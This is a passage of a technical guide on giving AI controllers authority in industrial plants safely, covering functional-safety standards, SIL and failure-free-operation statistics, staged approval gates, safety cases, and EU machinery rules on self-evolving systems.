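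Both views can be right about the same control room. An operator who tells the AI about the fitter, or sets its limits for the night, has time to think and contributes something the AI lacks, but adds little by approving the fortieth valve movement of the shift. Plants would do better to ask people for information and a few important decisions, and to rely on automatic limits for the rest. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that experts at a workshop likewise wanted fixed rules or physics models to check the AI's output in high-stakes nuclear uses, however good its explanations.

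## What do functional-safety standards demand of AI?

The tank's independent shutdown has to work when the AI, the runtime monitor and the operator have all failed. Functional-safety standards specify how reliable such protection must be and how engineers must develop it. They work well for circuits and hand-written programs but poorly for trained neural networks. The standards also matter when an AI controls the plant but provides none of the protection, because its mistakes affect how often the protection has to act.

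### How reliable must protection be?

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment acting correctly at the right moment. It includes the tank's shutdown but not a thicker tank wall, which protects passively. The basic standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable protection in any industry. Its current edition is from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2010). IEC 61511 adapts the approach of IEC 61508 to the safety instrumented systems of process plants. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, such as the interlock that stops a lathe when someone opens the guard.

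Engineers start from the accident they want to prevent. Suppose the tank's level would reach 95% once every ten years, and the company will tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years. Each occasion on which the shutdown has to act is a demand, so the shutdown may fail on at most one demand in 100. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into safety integrity levels (SILs):

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
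|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower figure but not its upper one, so a shutdown that fails on exactly one demand in 100 is at the most reliable end of SIL 1. The middle column applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the right-hand column to those that act more often or continuously.

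For a simple device that technicians test regularly,

probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

Suppose the level switch breaks unnoticed once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A broken switch then stays in place for about half a year, so the probability that the switch is broken when needed is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. If it were needed every week, multiplying this probability by the number of demands would give an overflow about every two years. That is far too often, because the switch breaks only once in 50 years and the first overflow would reveal the fault. When demands are frequent, the failure rate is the better measure. Once in 50 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is again SIL 1.

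ISO 13849 uses five performance levels, from a to e, based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d corresponds to SIL 2 and level e to SIL 3. Machine builders can also follow IEC 62061, which uses SILs.

### Random failures and systematic faults

The bands describe random hardware failures well. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will weld shut, but the rate across thousands of relays is fairly steady. A systematic fault, by contrast, is a mistake in the design, the program or the instructions that causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. The missing padlock at Buncefield was a systematic fault because the switch would have failed on any tank where installers had misunderstood the padlock in the same way.

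Duplication helps against random failures but not against most systematic ones. If two relays each fail on one demand in 100, independently of each other, both fail together on one in 10,000. Two copies of a program that mixes up metres and percentages fail together every time. IEC 61508 therefore requires software development and testing methods that become stricter as the SIL rises, rather than relying on a failure rate for software. A carelessly written program therefore cannot meet SIL 3, however good the hardware is.

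A trained model's errors are systematic too. A network that misreads a foggy camera image will misread the same image again, and so will a copy on a backup computer. The network's error rate in a test depends on which images the testers chose, even though it looks like a relay's failure rate. One error in 1,000 clear images reveals little about how often the network will misread foggy ones.

### Why a trained model fits poorly

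The main document on this problem is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged.

In conventional safety software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks that code. One requirement might be that the inlet valve must close within two seconds of the tank level passing 95%. If a neural network instead learns to recognise an overfull tank from camera images, the training images and their labels replace the requirement, and the 95% figure appears nowhere in the network. If the network misses an overfull tank, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct.

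Fixes to a neural network are also hard to isolate. A programmer can usually test a new rule for frozen gauges by itself, but adding foggy images to a network's training data may also change its answers on clear nights, so the team has to test everything again. TR 5469 lists this among the main obstacles to verification, along with the missing specification and the limits of test coverage.

Testers normally use code coverage to find the parts of a program they have not tested. If no test runs the branch for a failed sensor, for example, a coverage tool will report the gap. But a typical neural network puts every image through the same series of multiplications, so a single image can execute all of its code. Complete code coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next image.

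The surroundings can change as well. In one of TR 5469's examples, a model determines how close an operator may stand to a machine. If the plant later runs the machine faster, the distance sensor gives the same readings as before, but the distance the model allows is no longer safe. Letting the model keep learning creates another problem, because its behaviour then moves away from what engineers tested.

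### Where the AI is used, and what kind it is

TR 5469 covers three cases: AI working inside a safety function, conventional safety functions protecting equipment that an AI controls, and engineers using AI to develop a safety function. The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials belongs to the second case, because its alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active while the AI controlled it.

ISO/IEC offer a more detailed scale of usage levels, from A to D, as an example of a classification. The plant examples here are illustrations.

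| Level | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A camera system detects a hand in a press and stops the press |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without making its decisions | A model detects that the shutdown valve is getting stiff |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that decides automatically | A language model writes the program that shuts the inlet at 95% |
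| B2 | Only in development, for a function that does not decide | A language model writes the program that displays the shutdown valve's condition |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | An AI chooses the tank's setpoint and so affects how often the shutdown must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A model on an isolated office computer forecasts the plant's electricity use |

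The technology class depends on whether engineers can show that the AI has the properties a safety function needs. Class I covers AI that existing standards can handle, such as a linear formula that compares a tank's level with its inflow and outflow, using a few coefficients that engineers have chosen and checked. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the task, but known methods can fill the gap. A small network that monitors one type of bearing under a limited range of loads might qualify. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A language model that reads the operators' log and decides whether to shut down the plant would probably belong here.

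One system can contain components of different classes. The software library that performs a network's multiplications can be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III.

Existing standards are enough for Class I at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A to C. TR 5469 describes methods that could support them, including tests in simulation and on real equipment, a conventional backup, and limits on the AI's output. It also calls for checks that the simulator suits its purpose, can reveal faults, calculates correctly and matches reality.

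For Class III, TR 5469 gives no adequate method at any level from A to C. This affects even plants that would never put AI in a safety system, because a language-model agent that chooses the tank's setpoints is at level C if its mistakes can cause demands on the shutdown, as they can here. To bring it to level D, engineers would have to separate and restrict it so well that it had no effect on the safety function. Keeping it away from the shutdown's logic is not enough.

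This scheme allows an AI to learn during operation only at level D. This affects Phan and colleagues' AI, which retrains while the plant runs. If a plant counts the fallback as a safety function, every AI mistake that triggers the fallback is a demand on that function. The AI is then at level C, where it cannot retrain during operation.

### An AI outside the safety system still adds risk

The effect is easy to calculate while demands are fairly rare:

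accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Take the tank with a shutdown that fails on one demand in 100.

| Situation | Time between demands | Shutdown fails on | Time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 10 years | 1 demand in 100 | 1,000 years |
| AI that makes half as many dangerous mistakes | 20 years | 1 demand in 100 | 2,000 years |
| AI that causes a demand every year | 1 year | 1 demand in 100 | 100 years |
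| Same AI, better shutdown | 1 year | 1 demand in 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| Same AI, with a monitor that prevents nine demands in ten | 10 years | 1 demand in 100 | 1,000 years |

In the third row, the AI has made accidents ten times as frequent without changing the shutdown. The plant might not notice for decades, because the shutdown would work 99 times out of 100 and each success would suggest that the protection was sound. Counting demands gives a much earlier warning than counting accidents. If the level has reached 95% three times in the AI's first two years, the assumption of one demand in ten years is almost certainly wrong.

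To bring the risk back to its original level by improving the shutdown, engineers would have to upgrade it from SIL 1 to the top of the SIL 2 range. Adding a monitor may be cheaper, but it reduces the risk by the full factor of ten only if it fails independently of the AI and the shutdown, which it does not if it reads the AI's own level gauge. IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for protection running in the ordinary control system to a factor of ten.

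The second row shows that a good AI can reduce risk, but IEC 61511 makes this hard to claim. The standard does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Even if an AI causes a demand only once every 20 years, engineers must still assume at least one every 11 years or so unless the control system meets the requirements for safety systems.

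Engineers who cannot predict an AI's mistakes could assume the worst and design the shutdown for constant demands. The shutdown's own failure rate then determines the risk. To keep accidents to one in 1,000 years, the shutdown must have no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which is near the strictest end of SIL 2. The yearly-tested switch that breaks once in 50 years would fail about 20 times too often.

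An AI can also cause demands that the shutdown was not built for. Suppose the level in a tank is rising by 2 percentage points a minute when it passes 95%, and the shutdown slows the rise steadily to zero over four minutes. The level climbs ½ × 2 × 4 = 4 points and stops at 99%. If the AI runs two pumps together, which no operator ever did, and the level rises by 3 points a minute, the level climbs 6 points and the tank overflows. This happens even though the shutdown works as designed, so its failure probability is irrelevant. Engineers have to repeat the hazard analysis for what the AI is able to do, including combinations that operators have avoided.

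### The standards under revision

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 says little about AI, apart from advising against its use for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO and IEC are now developing TS 22440, a technical specification that builds on TR 5469. Its three parts contain requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British standards body, describes a joint working group of AI and functional-safety specialists. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, from its German counterpart, says engineers should use the requirements alongside existing functional-safety standards. TS 22440 keeps the three cases from TR 5469 and adds the use of AI to verify safety functions.

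TS 22440 has moved slowly. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the final text. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft that BSI published for comment covers Class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, Class II software. It excludes Class III software, although engineers may apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is complete, its rules for Class II will refer to a document that engineers cannot yet use.

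The software part of the new edition also affects AI that writes safety programs. IEC's summary of that part (2026) lists new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and for developers' tools. A compiler normally produces the same program from the same input, but a language model may not, so confidence in one output does not carry over to the next. Engineers can still test the finished program, but someone who has read the requirement independently should write the tests. If the model writes both, it can misread "close above 95%" the same way each time, and the program will pass despite the error.

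### Should AI perform safety functions?

Supporters of using AI in safety functions can point to dangers that conventional sensors detect badly. A light curtain stops a press when anything crosses the beam, but it cannot tell a hand from the sheet metal the worker is loading. A camera with a trained model might tell them apart and protect the worker during a task that the light curtain would keep interrupting. TR 5469 likewise gives new methods of risk reduction as the reason for considering this use of AI.

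AI can also be an extra layer of protection. If a model fails independently of the tank's shutdown and prevents four out of five of the overflows the shutdown would miss, the accident rate falls from one in 1,000 years to one in 5,000. Preventing four out of five is too little even for SIL 1, so engineers could not claim a SIL for the model, but the plant would still be safer. False alarms reduce the benefit. If the model wrongly shuts the inlet every month, interrupting the boiler's water supply, the operators will soon want to switch it off.

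Replacing a proven device is much harder to defend, even if the model does better in tests. Suppose a camera model replaces the level switch. It never fails in clear weather but fails half the time in fog. Fog is present 1% of the time, so the model fails at 0.5% of randomly chosen moments, which looks like SIL 2. But fog also prevents operators from seeing the tank, and half of all overfills happen in fog. The model therefore fails on a quarter of real demands, which is worse than SIL 1. The level switch has weaknesses too, but engineers have had decades to learn them, and they can test the switch by raising its float.

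For the tank, AI therefore makes sense alongside the switch but is a poor replacement for it. The case for AI is stronger at the press, where the alternative to an imperfect model may be protection that workers bypass because it keeps stopping them. With a fixed camera, constant lighting and one kind of workpiece, engineers could at least define the conditions in which the model has to work. A conventional device should then stop the press whenever the lighting or camera signal falls outside those conditions. The builder would still have to show how often the model misses a hand.

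## How much evidence justifies more authority?

Functional-safety standards set reliability targets for the tank's shutdown, but they contain no criteria for when an AI that has behaved well for a month may run at night or move the valve. The usual evidence is a period of operation without failures, which proves less than most people expect. Engineers therefore also have to use the plant's design and the limits around the AI to justify giving it more authority.

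### The rule of three

Suppose an AI fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a failure-free run leaves plausible, engineers can set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of such runs would include at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. It is not an estimate of the rate, since a perfect AI would produce the same record. Likewise, after n separate trials without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure per trial is about 3/n.

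The AI at ENEOS Materials ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, with no reports of operators taking over or of spoiled product. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/840, or about 0.0036 failures an hour. This evidence alone therefore can't rule out an average of one failure every 12 days.

| Time without failure | Hours | Upper bound on failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
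| 35 days | 840 | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 0.00034 | 4 months |
| 4 years | 35,040 | 0.000086 | 16 months |
| 342 years | 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 114 years |

The last row is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so a plant cannot show that it meets even modest safety targets just by accumulating operating experience. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the demonstration takes longer. The same calculation applies to road vehicles. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND estimate that showing a fatality rate of about one in 100 million miles would take 275 million miles of test driving.

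### What the rule assumes

The formula treats every hour as an independent test. Suppose the AI on the column is most likely to fail when it suddenly snows, and it snowed six times during the run. The run then contains six useful tests, however many hours it lasted. An AI that fails in 39% of snowfalls would still have a 5% chance of getting through all six.

The system must also stay the same. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Only another long run without failure restores confidence. Retraining an AI therefore restarts the count of failure-free operation, so it matters whether ENEOS Materials changed versions after the first 35 days.

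Conditions must not change either. The 35 days fell in January and February, so they included no summer heat.

Finally, someone has to recognise each failure. If an operator stops the AI and the level stays normal, the log does not show whether the level would have risen without the operator. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss this problem for a monitor that makes a car brake. They also show that when a log counts errors without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to use it cautiously.

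### The classic limits

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how long a system is likely to keep working. For an observer who knows nothing except that it has run for n hours without failure,

probability of t more hours without failure = n / (n + t)

After 840 hours, this gives 97% for one more day, 50% for another 35 days and 9% for another year. The same data are therefore much stronger evidence about the next day than about the next year.

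Other kinds of evidence help less than one might hope. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. A supplier's track record is also limited evidence. If eight similar projects have succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the next one's chance of success at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%.

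NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At a target rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, a single test system would take over a million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 systems tested together would take 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 nevertheless recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while accepting that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

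Butler and Finelli describe one exception, which matters for process plants. Testers can check software quickly if it makes few decisions in service and can be run much faster than real time. An AI that chooses a setpoint every 15 minutes makes 12 million decisions in 3 million hours, or 342 years. Simulating those decisions at a tenth of a second each would take about two weeks.

Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But confidence is then limited by doubt about whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results are correct.

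Specialists still disagree about what to do with these limits. Some reject failure probabilities for design faults and want better engineering practice instead. Others argue that, since nobody can demonstrate these probabilities, it is right to certify software by the practices used to develop it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between sets of practices means asking which leads to fewer accidents, which is also a question about probabilities. They also deny having set a universal limit, since a few lines of shutdown logic can support a much stronger reliability claim than an air traffic control network can.

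### Starting from what engineers already know

By the time an AI controls the tank, it has been through simulation, shadow mode and advisory mode, so its engineers already have some evidence of its reliability. Bayesian methods combine their earlier confidence with the operating record. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the AI fails once in 100,000 hours, and leave a 10% chance that it fails much more often. How far 840 failure-free hours lower that 10% depends on how often the AI would fail in the worse case.

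| Failure rate of the bad AI | Chance that it survives 840 hours | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 43% | 4.6% |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 92% | 9.3% |

A month of operation almost rules out the possibility that an AI is terrible, but it is little evidence about whether the AI is mediocre. The result also depends on numerical starting beliefs that engineers can rarely justify in detail. For this reason, conservative Bayesian inference considers every set of starting beliefs that fits the available evidence and reports the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes this method.

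Small doubts can dominate such a calculation. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that the probability of an accident is one in ten million per mission, but allows a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The overall probability is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because of that 10% chance. He suggests adding a backup claim, supported by other facts, that holds even if the main claim is wrong. If it is certain from the backup claim that the probability is at most one in 10,000, the overall probability falls to about one in 100,000.

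The evidence for starting operation also needs to cover only the early period, not a lifetime of use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type, which might make 1,000 test flights before certification and hundreds of millions in service. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months and the few aircraft flying then. If no failures occur, that record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this idea into a method for extending a rollout while containing the risk.

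This is the best mathematical argument for increasing an AI's authority in stages, but the steps are short if operation is the only evidence. Under the formula for an ignorant observer, 840 hours of failure-free operation give 90% confidence that only the next 93 hours, or about four days, will also be failure-free. Good evidence from the design allows longer steps.

Each increase in authority also means that the AI operates under different conditions from those in which engineers collected the evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how far evidence of a vehicle's safety in winter applies to the same vehicle in summer. The paper's example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confidence that the failure probability in each season is at most one in 10,000. Under these assumptions,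 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

For the tank, the equivalent assumption would be that a setpoint range of 55–65% is no more dangerous than 58–62%. Engineers would usually expect the wider range to be more dangerous. Hours of operation in the narrow range therefore provide little evidence that the wider one is safe, unless a separate argument shows that the extra range is harmless.

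### Gates with numbers

*BALLAST* proposes unusually explicit stage gates for its defence system. The AI changes only network addresses, but a badly timed change can delay commands and disturb the process. After the 14 days in shadow mode, the AI makes real changes for another 14 days, with twice the normal safety margin and at half the normal frequency. If the plant stays within its limits for 5,000 cycles, the AI moves to normal settings.

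By the rule of three, 5,000 clean cycles put an upper limit of 3/5,000, or 0.06% a cycle, on the violation rate. In the tests the AI made about 22.5 changes an hour, and at that pace a rate of 0.06% would mean a violation about every three days. The clean cycles also come from the cautious settings, so they are weaker evidence for the normal ones. At half the tested frequency, 5,000 cycles would take more than 18 days instead of 14.

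The proposed gate sets no limit on the number of attempts. An AI with a true violation rate of 0.06% has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Engineers should set the number of attempts in advance, or require a documented cause and repair before each new attempt.

Nobody has yet tried these gates on a real plant. In 50 simulated runs the AI caused no violations, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the chance of a violation per run. But when the team made the digital twin's pump and valve differ from the simulated plant's, as they would after wear, 50 runs produced five violations. The 5.8% bound therefore applied only while the twin matched the plant.

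Engineers would do better to base the number on the failure rate the plant can tolerate. Ruling out a rate above one failure a month takes about three months without a failure, however long each cycle is. If that is too long, they need stronger limits or other evidence.

### How DEPLOY-RL decides

Jang and colleagues start from a written contract that describes the conditions the controller must handle, of which 70% are normal and 30% include stresses such as sensor noise, delays and drift. The contract also specifies a fallback controller. Under its terms, a controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios, and the risk of approving an unsafe controller must be at most 10%.

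DEPLOY-RL then simulates the controller, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, where another run is most likely to change the decision. A neural network turns the results into a risk score, p. To check the network, the team compares its scores for 500 other controllers with their measured safety, and derives a margin q from the cases where it underestimated the risk. The decision follows from the two numbers:

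- If p + q is at most 0.05, DEPLOY-RL approves the controller.
- If p is above 0.05, it rejects the controller.
- Otherwise it abstains, and the fallback runs the plant.

With a margin of 0.01, a controller that scores 0.02 passes. One that scores 0.045 does not, because the total is 0.055.

In the simulations, DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision on 88.6% of controllers. Its rate of wrong approvals was 4.4%, compared with 8.6% for the next best method. Without the option to abstain, the rate rose to 16.4%. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, recalibration cut the rate from 19.4% to 9.2%.

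The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It limits the probability that a candidate is both unsafe and approved. If DEPLOY-RL examines 100 candidates and approves 50, of which ten are unsafe, the guarantee holds because ten out of 100 is 10%, yet one in five approved controllers is unsafe. If only 8% of candidates were unsafe, approving all of them would also satisfy the guarantee.

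The guarantee also assumes that the new controller is a typical member of the group used for calibration. Engineers who train many controllers and submit the one with the best simulated score break this assumption.

The definition of failure also matters. The score for each simulated run combines violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time, and a run fails if its score drops below 0.8. A violation rate of 10% lowers the score by only 0.05, which may be acceptable for paper moisture but not for a tank of petrol. DEPLOY-RL is most useful as a filter before shadow mode, which Jang and colleagues also recommend.

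### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument for why the plant should be safe, which neither a clean record nor a statistical gate provides. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence such as tests, calculations or operating records. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. "The AI is safe" is too vague to test, so the case needs specific claims such as "The AI cannot move the setpoint above 62%."

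A defeater is a reason to doubt the argument. It may contradict a claim directly, for example if someone finds a way to enter a setpoint of 70%. It may show that the evidence is false, as when a test report covers the wrong PLC program. Or it may show that the evidence is true but doesn't support the claim, as when a month of advice looks good only because operators removed the bad proposals. Engineers look for defeaters and either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt.

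Two methods from the University of York help engineers build such cases for AI. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the trained model. It has six stages: defining the model's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. For the tank, engineers would have to explain why the training data include enough sudden changes in steam demand, and test the model on data the training team has not used. AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, so a reinforcement-learning controller also needs an argument about its simulator and reward.

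SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system in its surroundings. Engineers describe where the system will operate, identify dangerous scenarios, and define how it will operate safely in them. They also have to show what happens when parts fail or conditions go beyond the plan. For the tank, this part of the argument covers the fallback, the runtime monitor and the operators. Neither method sets a required number of test hours, but both make gaps easier to find. A well-organized argument can still be wrong, so people who did not write the safety case should review it.

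### A case for the tank

Suppose engineers want to move the tank's AI from advisory mode to the first step of limited control. Their main claim is that the AI will not cause the level to reach the 80% alarm during 30 day shifts.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The PLC accepts only setpoints from 58% to 62%, changing by at most one point an hour | Tests with absurd and rapidly changing commands | The AI can write to the setpoint by another route |
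| The AI chooses safe setpoints | Operators carried out 600 of its 640 recommendations over 60 shifts, and the level never reached 80% | Operators rejected the dangerous ones |
| If the AI stops, PID control continues with a setpoint of 60% | Engineers disconnected the AI during a test | The AI freezes but keeps sending its last value |
| The shutdown at 95% still works | A recent test of its separate switch and valve | The AI's computer can change the shutdown's settings |

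The second claim is the weakest. If the 600 recommendations were independent, the absence of alarms would give a 95% upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the risk from each one. At that limit, an AI that makes eight changes a shift could cause an alarm every 25 shifts, and the trial lasts 30 shifts. But recommendations within a shift are not independent. Counting the 60 shifts instead gives an upper limit of 5% a shift, or one alarm every 20 shifts.

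The 40 rejected recommendations weaken the evidence more. If four of them would have caused an alarm, the AI acting alone would have failed in four of 640 cases, or 0.6%, which is above the calculated bound. Further months of advice would have the same problem, because operators would still filter the recommendations.

The engineers would do better to try to show that no permitted series of setpoints can bring the level to 80% than to argue that the AI chooses well. They disconnect the AI and move the setpoint between 58% and 62% themselves, as fast as the PLC allows, while steam demand rises and falls. They also calculate the worst case for demand changes they cannot create safely. If PID control keeps the level below, say, 68% throughout, the AI could choose its setpoints at random without causing an alarm. The engineers then need the advisory record only as evidence that the trial is likely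 to save energy.

The safety argument now depends mostly on the limits in the PLC, so reviewers should next look for ways those limits could fail. An engineer's laptop might be able to change them, or a software update might restore wider default values. The team can lock the settings and compare them with the approved ones before each shift. The argument also relies on the operators and the shutdown as backups. If the level rises by two percentage points a minute, a tank that starts at 62% instead of 60% reaches the alarm a minute sooner, but the time between the alarm and the shutdown stays the same.

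The repaired argument covers only the narrow range. At 55–65%, the engineers have to repeat the tests with PID control. Once the AI moves the valve itself, the case has to rest on the runtime monitor, the fallback and the level at which they take over.

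## What do laws and regulators require?

Binding rules cover only part of this subject. The European Union (EU) regulates machines with learned safety functions before they go on sale, but most texts for the people who run plants are guidance. A company can depart from guidance without breaking the law, though an inspector may ask why it did. None of the texts below requires a plant to take an AI through simulation, shadow mode, advice and limited control in that order, but several require parts of the method, such as limits on what a machine may do.

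### Rules for makers and rules for users

Product law mainly binds the company that makes or sells a machine. In the EU, the central text for machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers milling machines, robots and the pump that fills the boiler's feed tank, but not the tank itself, which has no moving parts.

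A company that adds AI to a machine it already owns can take on the maker's duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the Regulation defines "substantial modification" and that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. Broadly, a change is substantial if the maker did not plan for it and it adds a hazard or raises a risk that requires new protection. For example, if a workshop connects an AI to a lathe and the AI only adjusts the feed rate within the maker's limits, the workshop's legal duties change little. But if the AI is allowed to spin the workpiece faster than the guard can withstand, and the workshop has to fit a new guard and rewire the safety controls, it has to assess the lathe as if it had built it.

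Chemical plants come mainly under older process-safety law, which covers changes of every kind. In the United States, for example, the workplace safety agency OSHA requires sites with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to follow written procedures for managing changes in technology and equipment. Giving an AI control of two valves would normally count as such a change. The rule does not specify how long the AI must first run in shadow mode, so the plant must choose a period and defend its choice.

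### Learned safety functions in EU machines

Makers of most machines check their own product and declare that it complies. For the riskiest kinds, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a member state, must assess the product. The European Parliament's summary of the Regulation lists six categories that require this outside assessment, most of them familiar machinery such as vehicle lifts.

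Two of the six concern AI, and IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes both. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other covers machines with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately. For these machines, the compulsory assessment covers only the learned system. If a press maker builds in a camera model that stops the press when it detects a hand, the notified body has to examine the camera system, but this rule doesn't require it to examine the frame.

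An AI that adjusts the feed rate for a smoother surface performs no safety function, so it falls outside both categories. The Regulation's general requirements for control systems still apply, and some of them resemble the limits on authority described earlier. A machine with self-evolving control and varying autonomy must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may make changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

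According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but an older product with a learned safety function must also meet the new AI requirements. Its maker can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements.

For a second list of risky machines, makers may still certify themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which the EU has officially recognised as a way to comply. Makers cannot do this for the two AI categories. Reviewers were checking about 670 existing machinery standards and planned to add restrictions where a standard does not meet the new requirements. A press maker therefore cannot assume that an old press standard covers a new camera model.

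A further requirement applies if the AI runs on a separate server, such as one that sends spindle speeds to a mill. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. EN 50742, the standard meant to help makers comply, was due in October 2026, only three months before the Regulation applies. Machine makers asked for a delay until December 2027, but the European Commission told the April meeting that it did not foresee one.

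### What is "self-evolving behaviour"?

The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation contains no explicit technical definition of the phrase. Read narrowly, it could mean only systems that keep learning after they are on the market or, more broadly, any system whose behaviour comes from training, even if the maker froze it before sale. Intertek considers the Regulation's meaning much broader than many technologists would assume.

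Suppose the maker of the camera at the press trained it on 100,000 images and then fixed every parameter. Under the broad reading, the camera needs a notified body to certify it, but under the narrow one it falls outside the two AI categories and the maker may be able to certify it alone.

The broad reading, which includes frozen networks, fits the purpose of the rule better. The narrow reading is closer to ordinary language, since a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image and so does not evolve, but it would leave the two categories almost empty. TR 5469, the ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety, does not allow an AI to learn during operation if it can affect a safety function, so few makers could justify selling a safety component that learns in use. The reason for an outside check also applies to a frozen network, because engineers can't trace its errors to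 a faulty line of code. The broad reading is also the safer assumption for a maker, who at worst pays for an unnecessary assessment. A maker who wrongly adopts the narrow reading sells a product without a compulsory certificate.

A group of experts is still writing a guide to the Regulation that covers AI. The Commission has confirmed that this guide will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the first draft chapters are out. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) lists the notified bodies' own advice on the two AI categories. In a court case, judges will interpret the Regulation itself.

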